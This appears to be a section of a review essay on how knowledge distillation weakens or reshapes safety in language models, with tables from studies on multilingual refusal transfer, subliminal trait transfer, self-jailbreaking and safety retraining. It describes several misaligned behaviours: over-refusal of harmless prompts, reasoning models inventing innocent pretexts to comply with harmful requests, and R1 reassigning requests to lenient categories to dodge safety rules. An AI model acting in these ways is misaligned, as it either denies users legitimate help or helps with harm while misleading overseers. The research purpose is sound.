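Training on refusals can weaken them, just as training on harmless data can. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on refusals to improve safety in languages other than English, where models tend to refuse less reliably, but this mostly weakened refusals. (They are a different team from the one behind the Chinese-language audit.)

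The teacher was o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers recorded its answers to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages from XSafety, a set that covers 14 kinds of safety problem. They then used LoRA to fine-tune three instruct models on those answers for two passes. They tested the models on MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages, and GPT-4o judged the responses. Six of the ten test languages did not appear in the training data.

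The table shows the percentage of prompts that led to an unsafe response before and after distillation. "High-resource" languages have plenty of training text online, and "low-resource" languages have little. The overall figures also include English.

| Model | Overall | High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | Medium (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
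| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 → 13.9 | 8.6 → 9.2 | 10.2 → 13.8 | 20.2 → 20.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 → 21.6 | 2.9 → 16.9 | 5.6 → 24.2 | 7.2 → 25.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 → 8.3 | 2.7 → 4.4 | 6.1 → 7.9 | 8.0 → 14.1 |

These figures come from one training run per model, and repeated runs gave a different result for Llama. Its four runs averaged 12.4 percent, almost the same as before distillation, so distillation did not make it measurably less safe. Llama did not become safer either, although o1-mini was more than 9 points safer than Llama. Gemma's five runs averaged 19.7 percent, an increase of 14.7 points that is far too large to be chance. Qwen's five runs averaged 8.6 percent, a small but consistent increase.

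Gemma got worse by similar amounts in all three groups of languages, while Qwen got worse mainly in the low-resource ones. Some of Qwen's increase in unsafe answers may reflect better language skills, since it may now comply with requests it didn't understand before. In Swahili and Javanese, it gave fewer incoherent or irrelevant answers after training, and its unsafe answers rose by about as much. But Llama's unsafe answers fell by about 3 points in the same two languages. Its incoherent answers in Javanese halved, and safe ones took their place.

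The rate of unsafe responses also rose in larger students. It went from 3.2 to 11.6 percent in a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters and from 4.8 to 11.6 percent in a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion, but rose by less than a point in a Qwen3 model with 14 billion. Training all of the small Gemma model's weights instead of using LoRA gave an unsafe response rate of 19.8 percent, so LoRA isn't the cause.

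### Why the refusals backfired

Zhang and colleagues propose three causes. First, many of o1-mini's responses weren't plain refusals. Some prompts were multiple-choice questions about safe behavior or questions about controversial history, and o1-mini often discussed the subject carefully. Asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, it mentioned projects such as the Autobahn but put them in the context of his crimes. The distilled Gemma model learned to discuss the topic without learning o1-mini's judgment about how to do so. Given the same question, it listed ideas that had appealed to Germans at the time, with much less context about his crimes.

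Another language model labeled 57.2 percent of the 28,190 responses as simple refusals and 33.1 percent as "boundary" responses, which are safe but engage closely with harmful material. The remaining 9.7 percent fit neither label and included unsafe and irrelevant answers. Zhang and colleagues then trained new student models on the simple refusals alone.

| Student | Before | All of o1-mini's responses | Simple refusals only | Transfer ratio, simple refusals |
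|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | Not meaningful |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 0.64 |

Llama and Qwen were now safer than before distillation, closing about two thirds of the gap to o1-mini. This is strong evidence that the content of the responses matters and that refusals can transfer through text alone. But the change removed the unsafe and irrelevant answers along with the boundary ones, so the boundary responses may not have been the only problem.

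Gemma still got worse, so something besides the content must be involved. Zhang and colleagues' second explanation is that students amplify a teacher's small weaknesses, here the 3.1 percent of prompts that o1-mini answered unsafely. They cite earlier work on bias for this idea but don't test it. Their third is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases other abilities. All three students lost between 4 and 8 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, so forgetting clearly happened. But the loss was similar when they trained on simple refusals, which made Llama and Qwen safer, so forgetting can't by itself explain the loss of safety.

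Two gaps in the design limit the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues had no control group trained on the same prompts with refusals from another source, such as the student's own, so it's impossible to tell whether o1-mini's answers or the training itself harmed Gemma. They also did not measure whether a student trained only on refusals starts to refuse harmless questions. The GSM8K scores show that the student doesn't refuse everything, but it might still refuse anything that sounds sensitive.

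The choice of judge matters less. On a sample of 300 responses, GPT-4o marked 150 as unsafe and human reviewers marked 136. This difference is too small to explain Gemma's result, but it is about as large as the change in Qwen's.

OpenAI doesn't reveal enough of o1-mini's probabilities for a student to match them, but matching them might not have helped. *To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous 2025 submission cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that matching a teacher's probabilities reduced students' safety about 50 percent more than training on its answers did. Budathoki and colleagues found no such consistent difference.

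### Three routes to reasoning

Distillation can also make a student refuse too much. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared instruct models with reasoning models that developers had made by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, reinforcement learning, or distillation from a stronger model. In one test, the models judged whether an everyday action, such as telling a scared child that the dentist will hurt, was "wrong" or "not wrong". In another, they received questions about events from late 2025, after their training had ended, where declining to answer is the better response.

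| Measure | Instruct | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless moral questions refused | 0.52 | 82.73 | 15.77 | 32.00 |
| Unanswerable recent questions declined | 24.52 | 77.39 | 16.66 | 8.15 |

The distilled models' refusals seem to have had little to do with whether a question called for one. They refused nearly a third of the harmless moral questions, up from almost none, but declined fewer of the questions they had no way to answer. Kini and colleagues report that the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 80 percent for instruct models to 20 percent for distilled ones.

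Distillation did improve privacy. In this test, the prompt contains personal details of several people, such as email addresses, and a request for one of them. After three examples in which the model gives out such details, the instruct models leaked the requested detail 96.53 percent of the time and the distilled models 49.70 percent. After three examples in which the model declines, the rates were 22.36 and 5.12 percent.

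Kini and colleagues trained no models themselves, so their results don't measure how distillation affects a model that already has safety training. Their four distilled models are R1 students built from base models, and they compare these with instruct models, as the Chinese-language audit did. The three routes also overlap, since the supervised models belong to the s1.1 series and are therefore distilled too. DeepScaleR, one of the reinforcement-learning models, started from the smallest R1 student.

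Another problem with the averages is that the instruct group includes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with no distilled counterpart. Kini and colleagues report that accuracy on the moral questions fell from 59.14 percent in the instruct models to 52.49 percent in the distilled models. Without the unmatched model, the instruct average is 53.4 percent, so the fall is less than one point. The rise in refusals remains when that model is excluded, because none of the matched instruct models refused more than 1.5 percent of the questions. If the privacy scores use the same group, the gain after examples of leaking also remains, because the other four models would average about 95.7 percent even if the unmatched model leaked every time.

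It is less clear that the refusals reflect caution. The smallest s1.1 model refused 100 percent of the moral questions when it had no examples to follow, and none when the prompt included five worked examples. The model seems to have had trouble giving a two-word verdict, which the examples would fix. Three of the four R1 students, however, refused much more often with examples than without. The R1 students also refused 32 percent of the harmless questions but about 21 percent of the versions with instructions to ignore human morality, whereas a cautious model would do the reverse. Reading the answers counted as refusals would show whether the students declined to judge or failed to finish.

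### Harm in the explanations

Counting refusals misses harm in correct answers. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *DART* with questions about demographic groups. The student model had to decide whether the correct answer depends on a real difference between groups, and explain why. For example, a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic to direct its religious education, but an employer has no reason to consider ethnicity when hiring a programmer.

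Pan and colleagues trained a student model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on explanations written by a teacher, one of DeepSeek's chat models. For each of 4,800 training questions, they gave the teacher the right answer and asked it for a short explanation that avoided repeating offensive material. Training raised the student's accuracy from 39.0 to 68.2 percent, but some of its explanations got worse. In one case, the student correctly accepted a diocese's preference but claimed that Catholics have superior moral understanding.

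Pan and colleagues call this harm drift. They compared the student's explanations before and after distillation on 1,624 test questions, first with an automatic toxicity score and then with a language model as judge. The explanations became more harmful on 435 questions (26.8 percent), including 160 where they had been safe before. The teacher's explanations contained the same kinds of harm on only 2.0 percent of questions, so the student can't have copied most of this harm directly.

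The size of the harm is harder to judge. Median toxicity rose by 7 percent, from 0.0000381 to 0.0000408 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change no reader would notice. About two thirds of the 435 cases fell into a class that the paper labels "severe", which includes not pointing out a harmful assumption when the original model did. None fell into the worst class, which covers slurs, threats and graphic stereotypes. The judge's decisions matched human ones fairly well, and people agreed that about 85 percent of the cases it flagged in a validation sample were harmful.

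Part of the harm drift may come from the student answering more often. Before distillation, it refused or gave no usable answer on 26.8 percent of the questions, and afterwards it answered all of them. A refusal contains no explanation to criticize. If the questions it previously left unanswered overlap heavily with those that show harm drift, much of the drift comes from the student answering questions it previously didn't.

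Pan and colleagues then trained the student further on safer explanations for the 435 cases, which reduced the number of harmful ones to 119. However, they had taken the 435 cases from the same test set they used to measure this improvement, so it may not extend to new questions.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all of these experiments, a careful reader of the training data could have found at least a hint of what the student would learn. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that this isn't always possible. They had a model with a particular trait, such as a preference for owls, write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers picked up the trait, even after the researchers filtered out anything that referred to it. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

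A simplified version of their mathematical argument explains that condition. Suppose that the teacher and student start from the same weights, and that further training has shifted the teacher's weights by a small amount *δ*. For a given text, let the matrix *J* describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jδ*. If the student takes one small training step of size *η* to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

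$$\Delta = \eta \, J^{\top} J \, \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step never points away from the teacher's weights, whatever the text is about. Since *δ* contains everything that changed in the teacher, including its preference for owls, the student can acquire part of that preference by training on numbers. A student with different starting weights has its own matrix *K* and a different gap *g* between its outputs and the teacher's. Its step is *ηK*ᵀ*g*, which need not line up with *δ*. The argument covers only one small step, so experiments are needed to measure how much of a trait a fully trained student acquires.

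In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a teacher's weakened tendency to refuse passes to its student. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each served as teacher and student. The researchers weakened a teacher's refusals by subtracting a pattern linked to refusal from its internal activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes text), at several strengths. Each weakened teacher then answered harmless prompts from a pool of 1,000, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on the answers. A control student trained on the unweakened teacher's answers to the same prompts.

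The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model answered unsafely. The transfer ratio here is the student's increase over the control student divided by the teacher's increase over the normal teacher.

| Strength of weakening | Llama teacher | Qwen teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | Llama ratio | Qwen ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
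| 0.10 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 12 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 59 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 83 | 25 | 41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 92 | 33 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Llama's students stayed safe until their teacher had lost nearly all of its refusals, and then inherited a quarter to a third of that loss. Qwen's students inherited about a third of the loss even from a mildly weakened teacher, and up to 61 percent at the strongest setting. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 100 test prompts, but the increases at the two strongest settings are well beyond chance for both models. The Llama result at 0.25 is less reliable than the one at 0.20 because 19 percent of that teacher's answers in the safety test were garbled.

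The control students' rates rose by only one and two points, which is within sampling error. Training on harmless answers from a safe copy of the same model did almost no damage to refusals, whereas training on Dolly's reference answers did a good deal in some models. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that refusals weaken more when the training text is unlike what the student would have written.

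König and colleagues attribute the transfer to a hidden signal, but their data can't rule out that the student learned from visible clues in the text. Their training texts were full answers in prose, which can carry more such clues than numbers. A teacher with weakened refusals may write in a more eager tone or answer a borderline question that the normal teacher would decline, and the student could learn from either. Training a student from another model family on the same answers would help distinguish the two explanations. If that student also became less safe, the visible text would be responsible. König and colleagues also note that they did not try weakening the teacher with a random pattern, which would show whether the loss of safety depends on refusal in particular.

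### Why R1's students are a different case

Hidden transfer is unlikely to explain the behavior of the R1 students. The Qwen and Llama models they started from share no weights with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1 was trained from, and their sizes and architectures differ so much from the teacher's that its shift *δ* has no counterpart in the student. The same is true of most students that outsiders distill from a closed American model. If such a student answers harmful requests, the more likely causes are the visible content of the training text, fine-tuning that weakened earlier safety training, or a starting checkpoint that never had safety training.

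Inspecting the training data is therefore less reliable when the teacher and student start from the same open model than when they are unrelated. For example, a developer might fine-tune one copy of the model, use it to write training text, and train a second copy on that text. The second copy could lose refusals even if every example passed a data filter, so the developer would have to test it directly after training.

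DeepSeek did something similar when it built R1 itself, by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3-Base on reasoning samples from a checkpoint that had started from the same weights. Any safety weakness in that checkpoint could therefore have reached R1 by this hidden route, though it probably could not have reached the students that way.

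## Why students that recognise harm still comply

Distillation could make a student comply with harmful requests by erasing its knowledge of what is harmful, or by weakening its tendency to refuse requests it still recognises as harmful. In the second case, a developer should be able to repair the student with few examples, because it only has to relearn how to respond. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation, but the best evidence comes from students that started as instruct models.

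### Correct labels, harmful answers

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including two R1 students and three s1.1 models. On StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests, these models gave harmful answers 60 to 95 percent of the time. The models the paper lists as their starting points did so less than 5 percent of the time. The test method probably raised the reasoning models' rates, because it fixed their reasoning at 500 tokens and counted an answer as harmful if it contained one useful detail or some vague guidance.

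When asked to label the same requests as safe or unsafe, the reasoning models were right 95 to 99 percent of the time. This is evidence against forgetting, but the test's design weakens it. Every request in the set is harmful, so a model that labeled everything unsafe would score 100 percent. Asking for a label also directs the model's attention to safety, which an ordinary request does not.

The traces are better evidence because nothing in the prompt mentioned safety. In many of them, the model described a request as harmful and then suggested an innocent reason for it. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, although the user had not said so. In other traces, models treated the request as fiction, research or a hypothetical question, or speculated about legal exceptions.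 Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, since the model writes the pretext that an attacker would otherwise have to supply. In more than 85 percent of these cases, the model had correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in its trace.

Self-jailbreaking accompanied 20 to 60 percent of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The rest came without any such excuse, so they need another explanation.

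The s1.1 models probably did not copy the excuses from their teacher. Yong and Bach searched the s1.1 training data for the most common phrases, such as "maybe the user", and found none. The excuses also appeared in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, so they are not unique to distillation.

### Reading harm from activations

A model's activations at one layer are a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. If unsafe prompts tend to land in one region and safe prompts in another, the arrow from the average safe point to the average unsafe point is a direction in activation space. A new prompt's position along that arrow gives a harm score. For example, if there were only two numbers, and safe prompts averaged (1, 2) and unsafe ones (5, 2), the arrow would run along the first number.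 A prompt at (4, 7) would then score as fairly unsafe, and its second number would not affect the score.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns such a score from labeled examples. Tsatsos trained probes on four of the base models that DeepSeek used and applied them unchanged to the R1 students. The prompts came from XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as a request about killing a person and one about killing a computer process. The table gives each probe's AUC, which is the share of unsafe–safe pairs in which it scores the unsafe prompt higher and would be 0.5 for guessing.

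| R1 student | Base model | Student, base model's probe | Student, its own probe | Instruct model, its own probe | Rotation in student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.899 | 34.9° |
| Llama-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.948 | 35.1° |
| Qwen-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.951 | 31.2° |
| Qwen-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.948 | 30.5° |

The old probes worked about as well on the students as on the base models. The safe-to-unsafe direction in the students was rotated 30 to 35 degrees from the one in the base models, so the two still point mostly the same way. Based on the angle alone, the old probe should keep 82 to 86 percent of the separation that the student's own probe finds, and it kept 88 to 98 percent. Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and they rotated by similar amounts.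 Distillation therefore seems to have shifted the students' activations in general, not specifically those related to harm.

Probes trained directly on each model separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in the R1 students as in the instruct models. If the students refuse less than the instruct models, a lack of information about harm is unlikely to be the main reason.

The probes partly respond to alarming language. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, their AUC on the base models fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a text-only classifier. When Tsatsos applied the probes to the R1 students, they flagged 38 to 68 percent of the OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. He did not measure refusals or run a causal test, so his results show that the students contain information about harm but not that they use it.

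Refusal seems to depend on something separate from recognising harm. In their three instruct students, Budathoki and colleagues found that distillation in the chat format, which had damaged refusals most, also turned the direction linked to refusal furthest from its original position. It also narrowed the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along that direction. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports that a medical language model showed signs of concern about safety while reading the six harmful requests it answered, as well as 11 of the 14 requests it refused. No such signs appeared for 20 harmless requests. The numbers are small, but they show that recognition did not guarantee refusal in that model.

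### What changed inside s1.1-7B

Yong and Bach measured how recognition and compliance interact during a trace. Their evidence comes from one model, s1.1-7B, which was trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Yong and Bach derived a compliance direction from the starting model using instructions that made it either help or refuse, and a perceived-harm direction using instructions that made it label requests as unsafe or safe. On StrongREJECT, the compliance score was far below zero for the starting model and far above zero for s1.1-7B. They measured this score at the last token of the request, so reasoning training had made the model more ready to comply before it wrote any excuse.

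For 102 cases, Yong and Bach measured the model's compliance and perceived-harm scores before and after a self-jailbreaking sentence. They then had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, without changing the earlier text. The original sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9, while the rewritten sentence changed neither by more than 0.2. This tests the excuse's causal effect on the activations, but it doesn't measure how many harmful answers the rewriting would have prevented.

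Another intervention links the activations to behavior. Without it, s1.1-7B followed an excuse with a usable outline in about 90 percent of cases. When Yong and Bach added the perceived-harm direction to the activations just after the excuse, the model refused more often, and it refused more still when they added the direction more strongly. The model could therefore still refuse when its activations indicated harm strongly enough. This doesn't prove that its judgment improved, because the same addition could also make it refuse harmless requests.

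An excuse alone is not enough to produce a harmful answer. After Yong and Bach retrained the model with 50 added safety examples, about 37 percent of its safe answers still followed a trace containing an excuse. The model's compliance score had fallen, which suggests that its general readiness to comply matters at least as much as the excuses.

### Safe and unsafe traces

Zhao and colleagues judged traces and answers separately on WildJailbreak's disguised requests. The figures are percentages of all responses. QwQ-32B, trained with reinforcement learning, is included for comparison.

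| Model | Both safe | Safe trace, unsafe answer | Unsafe trace, safe answer | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 0.00 | 0.95 | 12.45 | 86.60 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 0.15 | 1.40 | 5.65 | 92.80 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.10 | 5.45 | 7.55 | 83.90 |
| R1 student Llama-70B | 11.20 | 8.45 | 17.05 | 63.30 |

For the R1 student, 79 percent of unsafe traces were followed by an unsafe answer, compared with 43 percent of safe traces. Zhao and colleagues conclude that unsafe traces are the main cause of unsafe answers, but the table shows only a correlation. A well-disguised request could make both the trace and the answer unsafe. The 43 percent also shows that a safe trace often did not prevent an unsafe answer.

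Trace length is also ambiguous evidence. The R1 student's traces averaged 698 tokens on prompts where it did worse than Llama, its starting checkpoint, and 357 tokens where it did better. Longer reasoning may cause the worse responses, or the traces may be longer because a student that is already going to comply has more to plan.

### Answering without a trace

Forcing a student to answer immediately is an intervention, so it gives stronger evidence. The table shows the percentage of StrongREJECT requests that each student refused. The last column shows what share of the refusals lost in distillation returned when the student skipped its reasoning trace.

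| Student | Starting checkpoint | With trace | Without trace | Lost refusals recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 95.21 | 37.29 | 79.79 | 73% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.00 | 46.04 | 88.54 | 87% |
| s1.1-32B | 95.00 | 49.38 | 64.79 | 34% |
| R1 student Llama-70B | 95.63 | 89.17 | 99.17 | All |

The two OpenThinker models regained most of their lost refusals without retraining, so distillation can't have erased the refusal behavior from their weights. But s1.1-32B regained only a third of its lost refusals, so the reasoning trace doesn't account for most of its loss. On WildJailbreak, the OpenThinker and s1.1 models gained less than 7 points each, while the R1 student gained more than 60.

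As with the largest R1 student, some of OpenThinker-7B's recovered refusals may reflect a general drop in capability, because its MMLU-Pro score fell from 39.04 to 15.96 without the reasoning trace. The s1.1 model had a smaller recovery in refusals, but this explanation doesn't apply to it because its MMLU-Pro score rose slightly, from 43.77 to 48.38.

Removing the whole trace can't show which part of it lowered the refusal rate. In another test, Zhao and colleagues replaced each trace with a short summary by GPT-4o, and OpenThinker-32B's refusal rate rose from 46.04 to 65.00 percent. When they put the trace's original first sentence back in front of the summary, the rate fell to 52.29 percent. For OpenThinker-7B, the summary raised the rate from 37.29 to 50.83 percent, and restoring the first sentence lowered it to 37.50 percent. The first sentence therefore accounted for much of the trace's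 effect on refusals in these two models, but it made less than two points of difference in s1.1-32B and the R1 student.

### When the decision forms

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) also reports that subtle differences in a trace's first sentence can fully determine whether a distilled model refuses. The pattern carried over between students of the same teacher, so they may have learned it from the teacher's traces.

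The decision may form even earlier in some models. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, none of them distilled from R1. A probe on the activations at the first token of the trace predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. The text of that token was of little use for prediction.

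Ri and colleagues then cut off traces after the first 20 percent and sampled eight final answers from each. The eight answers mostly matched on whether to refuse. Between 15 and 34 percent of full traces switched at least once between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance, but 71 to 92 percent of those switches made no significant difference to the answer. Some of the excuses Yong and Bach found may therefore justify a choice the model had already made, which would fit s1.1-7B's high compliance score at the end of the request.

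These results may not carry over fully to distilled students. In Ri and colleagues' tests, turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30 percent of prompts, a much smaller effect than Zhao and colleagues measured in the largest R1 student on WildJailbreak. Ri and colleagues also found that safety training on traces from an outside source made the outcome harder to predict from the first token, lowering the AUC by 0.11, while training on a model's own traces did not. Distillation also uses outside traces, so it might weaken an early decision to refuse.

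A model's tendency to refuse may also drop at the end of the trace, which could explain how a safe trace leads to an unsafe answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusals and tracked its score at each token in several reasoning models, including three R1 students. In the models that did poorly on safety tests, the score rose during the trace to about the level of safer models, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

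To test the cause, Yin and colleagues looked for attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, that lowered the refusal score at that point. Disabling about 3 percent of the heads brought harmful responses below 10 percent in poorly aligned models. However, the probe can't establish that the score measures only refusal. Its training examples were refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so it may partly detect harmful subject matter. If so, the high score in mid-trace shows recognition of harm rather than an intention to refuse.

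Adding questions about whether a request is acceptable to a student's reasoning trace can also make its answers safer. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, found that traces leading to safe answers often contained such questions, while those leading to unsafe answers almost never did. Because this was only a correlation, they also inserted the questions into traces. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, safe responses rose from 53 to 90 percent for the Qwen-7B R1 student and from 67 to 98 percent for Llama-8B.

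Part of this gain may come from the model refusing more often in general. When Ri and colleagues tried the method on Olmo-3-7B-Think, harmful compliance fell from 70.6 to 32.5 percent, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 21.2 to 44.9 percent.

### Students built from base models

A student can keep its knowledge of harm and lose the habit of refusing only if it was trained to refuse before distillation. The OpenThinker models, the s1.1 models and the largest R1 student had this training because they started from instruct models. The other five R1 students started from base models, which had not been trained to refuse. Tsatsos's probes show that four of those base models already contained information about harm, and their students kept it.

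Yong and Bach's comparison is therefore less informative for the R1 students. They identify the starting models of the two students they tested only as Qwen and Llama 3.1, and their footnote says another R1 student was built from an instruct model, which DeepSeek's model card contradicts. The comparison models gave harmful responses less than 5 percent of the time, which suggests they were instruct models. If so, the comparison has the same flaw as the Chinese-language audit, because it also measures the R1 students against models they didn't start from.

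Even so, the R1 students built from base models do have some tendency to refuse. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the Qwen-7B, Llama-8B and Qwen-14B students on WildJailbreak and found them much safer when they answered without a reasoning trace. They describe the trace as degrading the students' safety, but they compare the same students with and without the trace, not before and after distillation.

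The refusals that students give without a reasoning trace could come from the general samples in DeepSeek's training data, or from chatbot text that the base models had read on the web. Running the base models on the same prompts would help distinguish these sources. If a base model already refuses many of them, the student may have inherited the tendency and learned from R1's traces to override it. If it refuses almost none, the student must have learned to refuse from DeepSeek's data, though not reliably enough to still refuse after a long trace.

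## Training experiments that add safety to the student

Adding refusals to a student's training data tests whether distillation itself destroys safety. If it does, the refusals should either fail to make the student safer or greatly reduce its new reasoning skill. If the R1 students instead comply with harmful requests mainly because DeepSeek's data contained few refusals, a modest amount of safety data should fix them with little loss of reasoning skill. Comparing finished models can't settle this, because the results reflect the data developers usually choose. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models and concluded that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety, yet its three safest models were all reasoning models.

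### Refusals written by R1

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, retrained five of the R1 students on refusals written by R1. R1 seems a poor teacher for this, since *DeepSeek-R1* rates the model's safety without filters as moderate, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that it answered a substantial portion of unsafe prompts harmfully. But its traces often mention a risk that its answers ignore. For example, when asked how to hold a large event without alerting the police, R1 considered in its trace whether this was legal, then recommended encrypted messaging and invite-only platforms.

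The researchers collected prompts that plainly called for a refusal. They told R1 to look for legal and ethical risks as it reasoned, to refuse clearly if it found an obvious one, and otherwise to do as the user asked. They then discarded every response without an explicit refusal, which left 10,000 traces for direct requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks. They had also tried giving R1 detailed safety policies, but it sometimes avoided the strict rules by assigning a request to a more lenient category, which resembles the excuses Yong and Bach found in other models.

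Each student trained for one pass on these traces, at a tenth or less of the learning rate DeepSeek had used. The first column of scores in the table is StrongREJECT harm, from 0 to 1, under an automated jailbreak method, PAIR. The XSTest columns give the percentage of prompts the student refused in full.

| R1 student | Harm under PAIR | XSTest, unsafe prompts refused | XSTest, safe prompts refused | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
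|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.48 → 0.02 | 35.5 → 85.5 | 18.0 → 72.0 | 31.03 → 25.29 | 12.05 → 10.24 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.61 → 0.11 | 35.5 → 98.0 | 8.4 → 88.8 | 62.22 → 59.08 | 34.34 → 30.72 |
| Llama-8B | 0.71 → 0.25 | 24.5 → 87.0 | 6.8 → 35.6 | 50.57 → 50.57 | 33.13 → 30.12 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.72 → 0.15 | 24.5 → 87.0 | 4.8 → 23.6 | 66.67 → 71.43 | 51.81 → 50.00 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.73 → 0.27 | 26.5 → 81.0 | 4.8 → 18.8 | 73.57 → 70.12 | 53.01 → 52.41 |

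On requests without a jailbreak, the harm scores of all five students fell from between 0.25 and 0.62 to 0.00. The students probably became safer than their teacher, R1, on these requests, since a quarter of R1's unfiltered answers were unsafe in DeepSeek's own test.

A teacher's usual behavior therefore doesn't limit how safe its student can be. The student imitates only the text it trains on, and a developer can prompt the teacher to refuse and discard the responses that don't, just as DeepSeek discarded wrong answers to mathematics problems. The 15,000 traces equal less than 2 percent of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples, so DeepSeek could have added something similar with little extra effort. The result is strong evidence that the students refused weakly largely because their training data lacked such examples. However, the researchers used only plainly harmful prompts, and a teacher that refuses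 weakly may provide worse examples for requests that are harder to classify.

The main drawback was over-refusal. The 7-billion-parameter student's refusal rate on safe prompts rose from 8.4 to 88.8 percent, although the paper describes the increase in such refusals as slight. That student also refused 98.0 percent of unsafe prompts, so it barely distinguished them from safe ones. The gap between its two refusal rates shrank from 27 points to 9, and the smallest student's gap shrank from 18 to 14. The other three students became much better at distinguishing unsafe prompts from safe ones, with each student's gap growing from about 20 points to more than 50.

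Size alone is unlikely to explain this difference, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama student is barely larger than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen one. The two students with the worst over-refusal both started from Qwen's mathematics checkpoints, which may have been trained less on everyday requests. They may still have contained information about harm, since Tsatsos's probes found it in the original 7-billion-parameter student. But the new training set contained only harmful prompts followed by refusals, so it gave the students no examples of when to help.

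The students lost little reasoning ability. Averaged over MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, four students lost between one and two points, and the 14-billion-parameter student gained one. The paper's own averages look better because they include TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness on which all five students improved. On LiveCodeBench, every student solved between one and six fewer of the 166 problems. Each drop is within sampling error, but a drop in all five students suggests a small real loss.

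### Mixing safety data with reasoning data

Yong and Bach tried to keep an instruct model from losing its refusals instead of restoring them afterwards. They added 50 traces from STAR-1, a set of safety reasoning based on AI companies' usage policies, to the 1,000 reasoning samples used to train s1.1-7B. They then trained the model again from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined data. The new model refused more than 95 percent of harmful requests on safety benchmarks and kept its scores on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

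So few examples were probably enough because the Qwen model already refused such requests, and the examples only had to preserve that behavior while it learned to reason. The five R1 students built from base models might need many more. The capability tests covered mathematics and science, so they wouldn't show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

After their Chinese-language audit, Zhang, Lei and colleagues at China Unicom retrained R1 and all six students on about 50,000 samples. The samples combined safety instructions with ordinary reasoning traces, included to protect the models' reasoning. The table gives the six students' average percentages on CHiSafetyBench.

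| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risks recognized | 74.00 | 83.12 |
| Refusals | 59.36 | 66.92 |
| Responsible replies | 50.65 | 65.88 |
| Harmful replies | 3.13 | 1.55 |

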